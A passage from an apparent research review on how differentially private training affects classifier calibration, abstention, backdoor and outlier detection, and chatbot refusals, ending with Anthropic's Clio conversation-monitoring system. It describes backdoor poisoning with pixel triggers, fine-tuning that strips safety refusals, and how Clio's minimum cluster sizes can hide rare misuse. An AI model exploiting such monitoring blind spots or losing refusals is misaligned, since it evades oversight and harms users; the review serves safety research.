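Suppose that 20 of the 800 messages are in German, and the classifier gets only 10 of those right. Its calibration error on the German messages is 0.45, but the overall ECE is still 0.01 because the classifier is right about 750 of the other 780 messages, slightly more often than its confidence suggests, and this offsets the error on the German ones. Even without this cancellation, a group that makes up 2 percent of the messages could add at most 0.02 to the total.

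*Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) argues for measuring calibration separately for each class in multiclass problems. This can expose errors on a rare class, but not errors on a group spread across classes, such as German speakers.

### Private training makes classifiers overconfident

In the main controlled study, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers with and without DP-SGD on seven standard tasks. For text, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. For images, they trained simple classifiers on features from pretrained models. The table shows their results at ε = 8, including two corrections explained below.

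| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, private | ECE, ordinary | ECE, private | Private, after temperature scaling | Private, after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 91.4% | 85.0% | 0.028 | 0.149 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 86.4% | 82.8% | 0.070 | 0.166 | 0.085 | 0.049 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 93.2% | 89.2% | 0.043 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.020 |
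| QQP (are two questions the same?) | 90.4% | 86.9% | 0.089 | 0.130 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Food101 (photos of dishes) | 82.5% | 75.8% | 0.035 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| SUN397 (photos of scenes) | 70.4% | 68.4% | 0.106 | 0.130 | 0.076 | 0.104 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 83.0% | 79.5% | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.022 | 0.012 |

Private training raised the calibration error on every task, about fivefold on QNLI and more than fourfold on Food101. The increase was small on CIFAR-10, partly because the ordinary model was already poorly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues also looked at individual predictions on MNLI and SUN397 and found that the private models were close to 100 percent confident about nearly all of them.

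Lower accuracy doesn't explain the overconfidence. When the researchers stopped training an ordinary MNLI model after two passes through the data, it had 84.2 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.029. The private model was almost as accurate, but its ECE was nearly six times as high. Memorization doesn't explain it either, since the private model they examined was about as badly calibrated on its training data as on new data.

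Ordinary models can become overconfident too. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the later stages of training greatly increase these models' calibration error for little gain in accuracy. A developer can limit this problem by stopping training early, but private models need a different remedy.

### Why clipping raises confidence

Zhang and colleagues identify clipping as a major cause of poor calibration. On a simple artificial dataset, they raised the clipping limit from 0.1 to 10 while keeping ε at 8. Calibration improved substantially and accuracy barely changed. On MNLI, a higher limit helped only slightly, but removing clipping while keeping the noise greatly reduced the calibration error. They removed clipping only to test whether it was the cause, since training without it gives no privacy guarantee.

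An example shows how clipping can have this effect. Suppose some messages look identical to a classifier, and 80 percent of them are harmless. The right confidence in "harmless" is then 80 percent. In ordinary training, each example pulls on the model in proportion to its error on that example. At 80 percent confidence, each harmless example pulls the confidence up with a strength of 0.2, and each harmful one pulls it down with a strength of 0.8. There are four times as many harmless examples, so the pulls balance.

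If clipping limits each example's pull to 0.1, the harmful examples, which would have kept the confidence down, lose most of their pull. The confidence then keeps rising until the pulls balance again, at 97.5 percent.

Another test by Zhang and colleagues fits this account. They replaced many of the MNLI training labels at random, so that even the best possible model would be at most 60 percent confident. The private models were still close to 100 percent confident.

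Changing the clipping method doesn't reliably improve calibration. One alternative designed to do so lowered the error on all three image tasks but changed it by less than 0.001 on all four text tasks. The more recent *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes adjusting the clipping limit during training but tests calibration only on handwritten digits.

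### One correction for every input

Developers can also correct a model's confidence after training. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and T = 2, a confidence of 99 percent becomes 91 percent, and 60 percent becomes 55 percent. Platt scaling is more flexible because it multiplies the scores by a matrix and adds a constant for each class.

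Zhang and colleagues held back a tenth of the training data and fit the correction on it with DP-SGD. Each record enters only one of the two stages, so the whole procedure keeps the same ε and δ. Across the seven tasks and both methods, this reduced ECE 3.1-fold on average and lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

The average combines results of about 2.3-fold for temperature scaling and 3.9-fold for Platt scaling. After temperature scaling, the private QNLI model still had three times the error of the ordinary one. Fitting T without noise gave the same result, so privacy noise in the correction didn't cause the gap. But temperature scaling did better on SUN397 at ε = 3, where it reduced the error to 0.02, while Platt scaling left it at 0.28.

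A single correction can't fix calibration for a small group whose error differs from the rest. Suppose a private classifier is 99 percent confident about every message, but classifies only 91 percent of the English messages and 60 percent of the German ones correctly. Setting the temperature T to 2 lowers its confidence to 91 percent on every message. This matches its accuracy in English, but reduces the German calibration error only from 0.39 to 0.31. If German makes up 2 percent of the held-back data, it will have almost no effect on the choice of T. A separate correction for German would need language labels and enough German examples to outweigh the privacy noise.

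### Tests on unfamiliar text

Zhang and colleagues ran their text classifiers on datasets from other sources, which was the closest they came to testing unusual inputs. They fitted the corrections only on data like the training data.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, private | ECE, ordinary | ECE, private | Private, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
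| MNLI | SciTail | 78.5% | 77.6% | 0.135 | 0.217 | 0.117 |
| MNLI | RTE | 79.1% | 74.4% | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.159 |
| MNLI | HANS | 66.8% | 52.0% | 0.269 | 0.479 | 0.354 |
| QNLI | HANS | 53.8% | 50.5% | 0.197 | 0.493 | 0.385 |
| QQP | MRPC | 72.6% | 74.8% | 0.264 | 0.252 | 0.180 |

On SciTail and RTE, which are fairly similar to MNLI, the correction reduced the private model's error to about that of the uncorrected ordinary model. HANS is harder because it contains sentence pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shortcuts such as counting shared words. It therefore resembles the case that theory suggests is most worrying for safety, where the right answer differs from what one would expect from similar inputs.

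The private MNLI model was 52 percent accurate on HANS, little better than chance. At that accuracy, an ECE of 0.479 implies that its average confidence was close to 100 percent. Temperature scaling lowered its confidence to about 88 percent, which is still far too high. Scaling halved the calibration error on MNLI but reduced it by only a quarter on HANS.

Private training is only partly responsible for the poor results on HANS. The ordinary MNLI model was also overconfident, with about 94 percent confidence and 67 percent accuracy. Its ECE was 0.21 lower than the private model's, and about 0.15 of that difference came from its higher accuracy. The private and ordinary QNLI models were almost equally inaccurate, so nearly all of the difference in their ECE came from the private model's higher confidence. On MRPC, private training made hardly any difference.

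### Classifiers that may abstain

Many systems abstain when their confidence is low, passing the case to a person instead of answering. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works for private image classifiers. The paper measured how far a private classifier must reduce its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, to match the accuracy of a non-private classifier that answers every input.

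The best method tested saves copies of the model throughout training and abstains when many of them, especially the later ones, disagree with the final answer. It uses no extra privacy budget because all the copies come from a single private training run. Training five separate models and combining their answers worked less well because the five must share one privacy budget, so each needs more noise. The table shows coverage for the best method.

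| Dataset | ε = 7 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 86% | 84% | 73% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 78% | 72% | 59% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 93% | 83% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 26% | 20% | 4% |

When the model abstained based on its plain confidence, coverage at ε = 1 was only 13 percent for traffic signs and zero for CIFAR-10. A moderation classifier with such low coverage would send most messages to human reviewers.

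Some of this loss arises because private models make more mistakes that need filtering out. To separate that effect from poor selection of which inputs to abstain on, Rabanser and colleagues compared each classifier with an ideal one of the same accuracy. If a classifier is right on 80 percent of inputs, its ideal counterpart can answer only those inputs and make no mistakes. At 90 percent coverage, the ideal accuracy is 80/90, or 89 percent. Their score is the average shortfall from this ideal over all levels of coverage. On CIFAR-10, the best method's shortfall grew from 0.009 without privacy to 0.098 at ε = 7 and 0.152 at ε = 1.

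This comparison doesn't fully control for accuracy. A classifier with accuracy a that abstained at random would have a shortfall of a · ln(1/a), which is 0.09 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.35 at 50 percent. A less accurate model can therefore have a larger shortfall, which may explain some of the increase on CIFAR-10. Rabanser (2025) acknowledges in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that such ideals become loose when accuracy is low.

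Their evidence on rare cases doesn't depend on this score. In an artificial dataset with 1,000 ordinary points and one outlier from another class, every private model misclassified the outlier, and stronger privacy made the models more confident in the wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues then shrank one class in CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST by varying amounts, from half its usual size down to 1 percent, which left about 50 or 60 images.

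The ordinary models were least confident about the rare class, and within that class they were more confident when they were right. With stronger privacy, the models' confidence on the rare class spread over the whole range. When the class was very small, these models were often more confident about their wrong answers than their right ones, so a confidence cutoff would reject right answers before wrong ones.

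Recalibration can't fix this if it keeps the order of the scores. With two classes, temperature scaling lowers every confidence above 50 percent but never changes which of two cases has the higher confidence. Rabanser shows that such a correction can make the stated confidence more accurate without improving the choice of cases to abstain on. Improving that choice would take a score that uses other information, such as the disagreement between saved copies of the model.

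### When private training helps to find outliers

Private training can also make unusual records easier to detect. In *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, Du, Jia and Song (2019) trained autoencoders on 60,000 images of handwritten digits mixed with some letters. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A model that has learned only the digits should reconstruct the letters badly, so a large error marks an outlier. The table shows how well the error separated letters from digits in the training data. A score of 100 means every letter had a larger error than every digit.

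| Letters in the training data | Ordinary training | Noise multiplier 1 | Noise multiplier 5 | Noise multiplier 10 | Noise multiplier 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 90.2 | 65.9 |
| 0.5% | 92.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 91.9 | 70.3 |
| 5% | 84.3 | 94.9 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 86.6 |
| 10% | 72.2 | 81.9 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 88.5 |

Private training helped most when there were enough letters for the ordinary model to learn them. With 60 letters, or 0.1 percent of the training data, the ordinary model already detected letters almost perfectly, and a noise multiplier of 10 made detection worse. Too much noise also stops the model from learning the digits.

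Du and colleagues prove a theorem that describes the same trade-off, in which more outliers require stronger privacy but very strong privacy slows learning. But the theorem applies only in extreme cases. With 60,000 records and 95 percent certainty, it guarantees a difference between outliers and normal records only if ε is below about 0.0015, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

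One experiment tested how well detectors found abnormal sessions in logs from a large computer system. The best earlier detector missed 619 of 16,838 abnormal sessions and raised 833 false alarms. A version trained with clipping and noise missed 383 and raised 762 false alarms with one setting, and missed 123 and raised 1,040 with another. These results were among the best from several settings, so they may somewhat overstate the improvement. The training data contained only normal sessions, so the model's failure to learn outliers can't fully explain the gain.

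In another experiment, Du and colleagues altered four pixels in 1 percent of the training digits and gave those digits wrong labels. The ordinary classifier then gave the attacker's label to 97 percent of altered test images. Clipping without noise cut this to less than 1 percent and raised the score for detecting the altered training images from 27 to 92. As in the overconfidence example, clipping reduced the influence of records that contradicted the majority, but here those records came from an attacker.

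Whether this helps or hurts depends on what an evaluator measures. These detectors measure a model's error on records whose content or label is already known, so patterns the model never learned stand out. A classifier labeling a new message has no correct label to compare with and can only assign one of a fixed set of classes. If it never learned the rare class, it may assign a common one with full confidence.

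A developer searching real logs for strange conversations might therefore benefit from using a private model's prediction errors, if the noise is moderate and the strange conversations are common enough for an ordinary model to learn. The people who read the flagged conversations would see them without any privacy protection. A developer who relies on a moderation classifier's confidence should instead expect private training to hurt, especially for classes with only a few dozen examples.

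### Little direct evidence from language models

The clearest measurements of calibration under DP come from older classifiers, but recent work suggests that private training can also make text-generating models less certain. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too new for its original training data. They then had the model write articles on those topics and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported.

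The share was 32.9 percent before fine-tuning, 37.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8. The model had therefore learned nothing measurable about these topics at ε = 8. It still wrote full articles with false claims instead of leaving out information it hadn't learned. Private fine-tuning made no significant difference on topics from the model's original training data.

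The private language models spread their probability over more possible next words, whereas Zhang's private classifiers were too confident in a single label. The wider spread doesn't show that the language models were worse calibrated, because Ramesh and colleagues don't report whether confidence matched accuracy. A model that has learned less should also be less confident. They measured the spread on articles from the fine-tuning data, which the ordinary model had gone through 15 times, so its greater certainty was reasonable.

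Training on synthetic text doesn't necessarily damage calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned language models without DP, using the models' own correct answers for mathematics and trivia questions. The average ECE across its tasks was 0.034, compared with 0.135 for a version trained by reinforcement learning. But the method aimed to make confidence match correctness, and the synthetic answers didn't imitate a private dataset. Language models can also become overconfident without any privacy method, as *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) shows for several models after the usual post-training.

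No published study appears to measure expected calibration error (ECE) on rare inputs for generative language models after private fine-tuning or training on private synthetic data. Such a study wouldn't settle how these models handle dangerous requests, because a chatbot refuses according to a learned policy, not a cutoff on a confidence score.

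## Experiments on refusals in language models

The effect of private training on a chatbot's refusals should depend on where the model learned them. If it learns them from the private data, DP should weaken the refusals that have few examples, as it did for rare digits and cat photos. If the model already refuses dangerous requests and a developer then fine-tunes it on harmless private data, DP might instead preserve its refusals. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new data is unrelated to safety, and DP limits how much the new data can change the model.

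No published experiment appears to test whether DP weakens rare refusals that a model learns from private data, but one small experiment tests whether DP protects refusals a model already has. Both situations can arise. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training data, reports that base models almost never refuse. Models mostly learn to refuse during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches them to respond to requests. A company that used DP from that stage onward would depend on its private data to teach refusals, while one that fine-tuned a finished chatbot would mainly risk losing the refusals it already had.

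### Private fine-tuning of a model that already refuses

*Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (2024) reports the direct test in an appendix. The researchers fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B Instruct, a chatbot from Mistral, to summarize conversations from the SAMSum dataset, once without DP and once with DP at ε = 8. They chose SAMSum because some of its conversations contain cursing or harassment. They gave each model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the replies. The table shows how often each model complied with the harmful requests.

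| Safety instructions in the prompt | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without DP | Fine-tuned at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 64% | 48% |
| Short | 1% | 38% | 9% |
| Mistral's | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| Llama's | 0% | 39% | 7% |

DP prevented more than half of the increase in compliance when the prompt had no safety instructions, and about 80 percent when it had some. The private model declined at most 2 percent of the harmless requests, so it didn't achieve this by refusing everything.

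The researchers attribute the private model's remaining refusals to DP limiting the influence of each unsafe conversation. A simpler possibility is that the private model learned less from SAMSum in general, so it changed less. A non-private model might have kept just as many refusals if its training had stopped early, when its summaries were as good as the private model's, but the safety test didn't include such a model.

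The explanation also depends on how fine-tuning weakens safety. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses gradients to trace lost safety to particular training examples, many of which look harmless. Clipping should help a lot if a few examples with large gradients cause most of the damage. DP should help much less if thousands of examples each push the model slightly in an unsafe direction, because it limits the effect of individual records but not of a trend they share. The same paper describes models that became harmful in unrelated ways after fine-tuning on insecure code. The gradients of the insecure code tended to point in the same direction as those of the later harmful replies. DP probably wouldn't prevent this if most of the dataset was insecure code.

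The Mixtral test doesn't break down the results by type of harm. The private model's compliance rose by 5 to 12 points, so the model could have lost every refusal for a type of harm that made up five of the 100 requests.

### What studies of private alignment measured

Developers often train a model on pairs of replies to the same request, in which one reply is the one people prefer. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. A private dataset of such pairs could teach a model to refuse, because the preferred reply to a harmful request is often a refusal.

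Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, applied differential privacy (DP) to preference training on Llama-8B, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-7B. A separate model scored the trained models' replies to 300 prompts. With the best method, Llama-8B scored 1.49 at ε = 1, 1.70 at ε = 2 and 1.88 at ε = 3, compared with 1.87 without DP, so privacy at ε = 3 did not lower its score.

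These scores may be unreliable. The same model scored higher at ε = 0 (1.60), where it can't learn anything from the data, than at ε = 1. The paper's text and table also disagree about some results. By the paper's formula, the noise added to each weight at ε = 3 would be about seven times the maximum length of the whole batch's gradient, which makes it hard to see how the model could match ordinary training. Even if the scores are reliable, they don't measure refusals, because the prompts covered factual questions, reasoning, summaries and creative writing.

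Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, got a much worse result from DP-SGD. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on Anthropic's dataset of 161,000 dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. At ε = 16, the model ranked the preferred reply higher in 55 percent of test pairs, compared with 64 percent after ordinary training and 50 percent for guessing. Changing the clipping limit didn't clearly help. But they took their basic settings, including a batch size of 64, from non-private training. That batch size is very small for DP-SGD, and better tuning might have recovered some of the loss.

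Preference training may also be unusually sensitive to noise. *Vision Paper* (2026) points out that each DPO gradient is the difference between the gradients of two replies, which gives a weak signal early in training. It conjectures that the number of preference pairs needed grows as 1/ε². If so, halving ε would require four times as many pairs.

Jiang and colleagues then developed a method that protects only which reply a person preferred and treats the request and both replies as public. At ε = 1, the Qwen model's accuracy was 63.6 percent, close to the 64.8 percent it reached with ordinary training. The two methods' values of ε aren't comparable, because the methods protect different information.

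Protecting only the preference should do much less damage to rare refusals. A simple method with the same guarantee flips each preference with a probability of 27 percent at ε = 1. If ten pairs taught one kind of refusal, more than half would be flipped only about 3 percent of the time. A noisy count at the same ε would almost always miss a category with ten people. But when someone talks to a chatbot about self-harm, the conversation usually needs protecting too, and this method protects only the preference. The main results also combine helpfulness and harmlessness, so they don't show refusal rates for each type of harm.

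In *PSA*, Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured refusals more directly. They used steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it generates text without changing its weights. They gave the model pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair showing the desired behavior, and recorded the difference in activations between the two. They clipped these differences, averaged them, added noise and used the result to steer the model toward the behavior. They tested seven behaviors, including refusal, on four models with two to seven billion parameters.

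The refusal experiment used 408 examples and a total ε of 4.7. GPT-4 scored replies from Llama-2 7B out of ten. The average was 7.86 without steering, 7.98 with ordinary steering and 7.88 with private steering. Ordinary steering raised the average by only 0.12, so there was almost no effect to preserve, and private steering kept just 0.02 of it. In multiple-choice tests, private steering was sometimes better than ordinary steering at producing refusals.

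Steering also pushes every reply in the same direction. If four of the 408 examples concerned one rare harm, they would contribute about 1 percent of the average. Steering with that average could make the model more likely to refuse in general without teaching it to recognize that harm.

Private synthetic data can replace real requests in alignment training too. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning worked about as well with synthetic instructions generated under DP as with real ones. This result is based on win rates (how often a judge preferred the model's replies to a baseline's), not refusal rates.

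### Stock refusals behave like arbitrary strings

Many chatbots refuse with nearly the same words every time. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests, and half of its replies began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary requests, the most common opening appeared in only about 1 percent of replies.

This team, not the one that studied calibration, tested how models learn such stock refusals. They trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, on new requests as well as those in the training data. A model can therefore learn the words of a stock refusal without learning anything about why a particular request is dangerous.

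They also measured how strongly training on different replies would change the model. The table shows the gradients for replies to the same four harmful requests. The last column compares each gradient's direction with that of the stock refusal, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

| Reply the model is trained to give | Gradient length | Similarity to stock refusal |
|---|---|---|
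| Stock refusal | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural refusal written for the request | 7.3 | −0.05 |

The natural refusals had short gradients because the model already assigned their wording a fairly high probability. Zhang and colleagues didn't use DP, but simple arithmetic suggests that clipping would reduce the stock refusal's advantage. With a limit of 1, gradients of 58.6 and 7.3 would both shrink to 1, which would remove the eightfold advantage. With a limit of 30, the advantage would be fourfold. Low limits are common. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) reports that the best private models came from a limit so low that it clipped almost every gradient.

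Suppose a training set contains 1,000 stock refusals and 9,000 harmless examples, and the harmless examples have gradients of length 7.3. Without clipping, the refusals account for about 47 percent of the total influence on the model's updates. Clipping every gradient to a maximum length of 1 reduces that share to 10 percent. Clipping could therefore greatly slow the learning of stock refusals, even without added noise.

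The real difference is probably smaller than eightfold. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient over all the weights being trained, but these measurements cover only the model's final layer and combine four requests. The gradients from four copies of the same refusal point in similar directions and add up, while those from four different replies partly cancel out. If the gradients were perfectly aligned for the stock refusals and unrelated for the natural ones, the difference for a single example would be only fourfold.

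This alignment could also help the model learn stock refusals despite the noise. If a thousand examples use the same refusal sentence, its wording has a support count of 1,000 even if each type of harm has only ten examples. Learning when to use that sentence is harder, because for a rare harm it may depend on only those ten. Natural refusals benefit less from repeated wording, so they might do worse than stock refusals under DP. Settling this would require an experiment with DP.

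Tests of memorization offer a rough analogy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) planted strings in training data, repeated them different numbers of times and tried to extract them from the trained models. By the paper's measure, clipping alone raised the number of repetitions needed for extraction from 10 to 50 in one model, but it made almost no difference in VaultGemma. With both clipping and DP noise, none of 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded. If models learn stock refusals the way they learn planted strings, noise could stop them from learning a refusal that appears only a few dozen times. But most stock refusals appear far more often than that, and they are in ordinary English, which the model has already learned.

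### Natural refusals start safer, but further tuning still damages them

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well refusals survive later training. They trained three base models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones. The replies to the harmful requests were either stock refusals, the usual replies of a finished chatbot, or natural refusals that explained the problem with the request. They then trained each model on another 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful replies to AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests.

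| Model | Type of refusal | After safety training | After further tuning | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| | Usual chatbot reply | 46.5% | 63.8% | 17.3 |
| | Natural | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
| | Usual chatbot reply | 18.3% | 73.2% | 54.9 |
| | Natural | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 |
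| | Usual chatbot reply | 37.7% | 68.7% | 31.0 |
| | Natural | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 |

The models trained on natural refusals gave the fewest harmful replies at both stages, but it is less clear that their refusals lasted better. On Qwen, the share of harmful replies rose more with natural refusals than with stock ones, and on Mistral it rose almost as much. The increase was clearly smaller only on Llama. In a second test on Llama, with math problems as the further training, the refusal rate fell less with natural refusals (from 68 to 34 percent) than with stock ones (from 61 to 16 percent).

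All three models became much less safe after training on harmless data, regardless of which refusals they had learned. DP reduced this kind of damage in the Mixtral test, so private fine-tuning might have preserved more of these refusals too.

### Synthetic examples of refusals

The natural refusals were synthetic data that Zhang and colleagues generated by asking a chatbot to analyze why each request was harmful and then respond appropriately. Llama's chatbot at first produced stock refusals for 94 percent of the requests, so the researchers weakened its tendency to refuse. Afterward, only 0.2 percent of the replies began with a standard refusal phrase, and the average reply was about three times as long.

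Synthetic data helped with safety here, and training on natural refusals didn't make the model refuse everything. On XSTest, which contains both unsafe requests and harmless ones that look dangerous, the Llama model refused 9.6 percent of the harmless requests after training on natural refusals and 9.2 percent after training on stock refusals. It refused about 76 percent of the unsafe requests in both cases.

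The method needed harmful requests to start from. A developer could take these from public datasets, or have a model write them, for every type of harm they can name. *How I Aligned Your Model* uses templates to produce safety examples on a large scale in many languages, including culturally specific harms and requests that use jailbreaks. This could supply refusals in languages where a company's logs contain only a few cases.

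Preference training makes rare examples harder to obtain because it needs a bad reply as well as a good one. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, most harmful prompts produced no pair because the fine-tuned model never complied with them, and the researchers chose not to use harmful replies from another model. The support count in such a dataset is the number of harmful requests the model complied with, rather than the total number of harmful requests. A million requests might yield only a few dozen usable pairs, whose signal DP noise could then obscure.

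Synthetic examples added to protect privacy can also affect safety. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) added training pairs that taught models not to reveal made-up personal identifiers, without using differential privacy. As they added more pairs, the share of test pairs in which a 270-million-parameter model preferred the harmless reply fell from 46.1 to 42.7 percent. A two-billion-parameter model showed no steady decline.

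This is weak evidence of harm. The drop amounts to about five of the 150 test pairs, and both models preferred the harmful reply more often than not even before the change. The length of training was also fixed, so adding synthetic pairs cut the share of harmlessness pairs from half of the training data to about a quarter. But the share of helpfulness pairs fell just as much, and helpfulness didn't decline.

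### Why refusal scores can mislead

A chatbot can reply safely without refusing, for example by answering a question about self-harm with sympathy and a crisis line number. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, scored the same models with one judge that checked for refusals and another, Llama Guard, that checked for harmful content. The two measures gave different results on how fine-tuning had affected safety.

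Safety judges can also mistake poor writing for unsafe behavior. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, some of the models answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labeled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone cause harm. The Mixtral result also relied on Llama Guard, so it may have the same problem. The ordinary model may have adapted so strongly to writing summaries that some of the replies labeled unsafe were only odd. Very strong privacy could cause the opposite error. If noise damages a model so much that it can't write useful instructions, a judge may call it safe even though it never refuses.

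Results also depend on when the model is tested. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the fine-tuning data and then improved, ending close to its starting level in their two larger models. A private model learns more slowly, so it and an ordinary model may be at different stages of this process after the same number of passes.

Different scoring methods can give conflicting results on whether safety training worked. When Zhang and colleagues scored one set of replies in several ways, Llama Guard classified 92.5 percent of the base model's replies as unsafe, compared with 44.6 percent after training on stock refusals. But StrongREJECT, which scores how far a reply fulfills a harmful request, rated the base model slightly safer, at 0.26 compared with 0.29. Training on the natural refusals gave the best results on both measures,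 but 5.2 percent of the resulting replies contained highly specific harmful details, compared with 4.0 percent after training on stock refusals.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether DP erases rare refusals, researchers would need to control how many examples of each type of refusal are in the training data. They could start with a base model and 100,000 training conversations, and choose 20 types of harmful request. Four types would have 10 examples each, four would have 30, and the others would have 100, 300 or 1,000. Each example should come from a different simulated user, so that the number of privacy units containing each type is the same whether the unit is a conversation or a user. Changing which types are rare from one run to the next would separate the effect of rarity from the effect of the topic's difficulty.

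Some of the types should be invented rules, such as refusing questions about a fictional chemical while answering similar questions about others. Like the invented creatures in ContinuousBench, these rules would be new to the base model, and it couldn't work them out from similar requests.

The researchers would train the model in five settings: without DP, with clipping alone, and at ε = 1, 3 and 10. They would test each setting with stock refusals and with natural refusals, using three random seeds for each, for 30 runs in total. Every run would include both common and rare refusals, so they wouldn't need separate runs for each number of examples.

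Researchers would also need to separate the loss of refusals from a general loss of ability. They could save copies of the ordinary model throughout training and compare each private model with the copy that is equally helpful. If the private model refuses fewer rare requests than that copy, lower overall quality can't be the whole explanation.

Existing tests have too few prompts to measure changes in refusals reliably for each type of harm. SORRY-Bench, one of the benchmarks Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, has 440 prompts for 44 types of harm, so one changed answer moves the result for a type by 10 percentage points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 90 to 80 percent, researchers need about 200 prompts for each model and type of harm, or about 435 to detect a fall from 95 to 90 percent. The prompts should all be different, since repeating one gives much less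 information about the others. Researchers also need harmless requests that resemble each type of harmful one, to catch models that refuse too much. At least two judges should score the replies, and people should check a sample for safety and coherence.

Researchers could use the same test set to check whether DP protects refusals a model already has. They would fine-tune a finished chatbot on private data with no safety content, then compare versions trained with and without DP that do the new task equally well. This would fill the main gap in the Mixtral test.

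Further runs could replace the real refusals with private synthetic copies, or add 100 examples written specifically for each type of harm. Suppose ordinary training needed 30 examples to reach a 90 percent refusal rate, and private training at ε = 3 needed 300. If the added examples made up for that difference, a developer could teach rare refusals without giving up the privacy guarantee, at least for harms someone had thought to include.

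## Private summaries of real chatbot conversations

Studying what people do with a model can help developers discover harms that nobody thought to test for. But a popular chatbot has far more conversations than staff could read, and many of them are private. Anthropic and Google have each built a system that uses language models to sort large numbers of conversations into topics and briefly describe each one. Anthropic's Clio protects users with instructions to the models, minimum topic sizes and automated checks, while Google's Urania has a differential privacy (DP) guarantee.

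### How Clio turns conversations into topics

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with five main steps:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Clio converts the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
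3. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from each remaining cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
5. Another check by a language model removes descriptions that could identify a person or a small group.

In an analysis of 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10 percent of the originals, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

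Dropping small clusters can also remove rare misuse. Anthropic says in its announcement of Clio that it filters out rare topics intentionally, because they might be specific to individuals. The company hasn't published the minimum sizes. Tamkin and colleagues also keep the number of clusters secret, because people running coordinated abuse could use it to work out how much activity would escape notice. If the minimum were 50 conversations, a company would need about 1.35 million replies to expect 50 self-harm failures at the rate Williams and colleagues found. All 50 would also have to end up in the same cluster.

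Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy by having Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics. Clio matched 94 percent of them to the right topic. Its accuracy fell to 84 percent on 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical topics. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful content. The topics averaged about 1,000 conversations each, so these figures don't show how Clio would handle a topic with only ten.

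### Safety uses and blind spots

Anthropic's safety team uses a less private version of Clio. This version keeps small clusters, so the team can see rare misuse that the minimum cluster sizes hide from researchers and the public. It also skips the final audit and lets a few authorized employees trace results to individual accounts.

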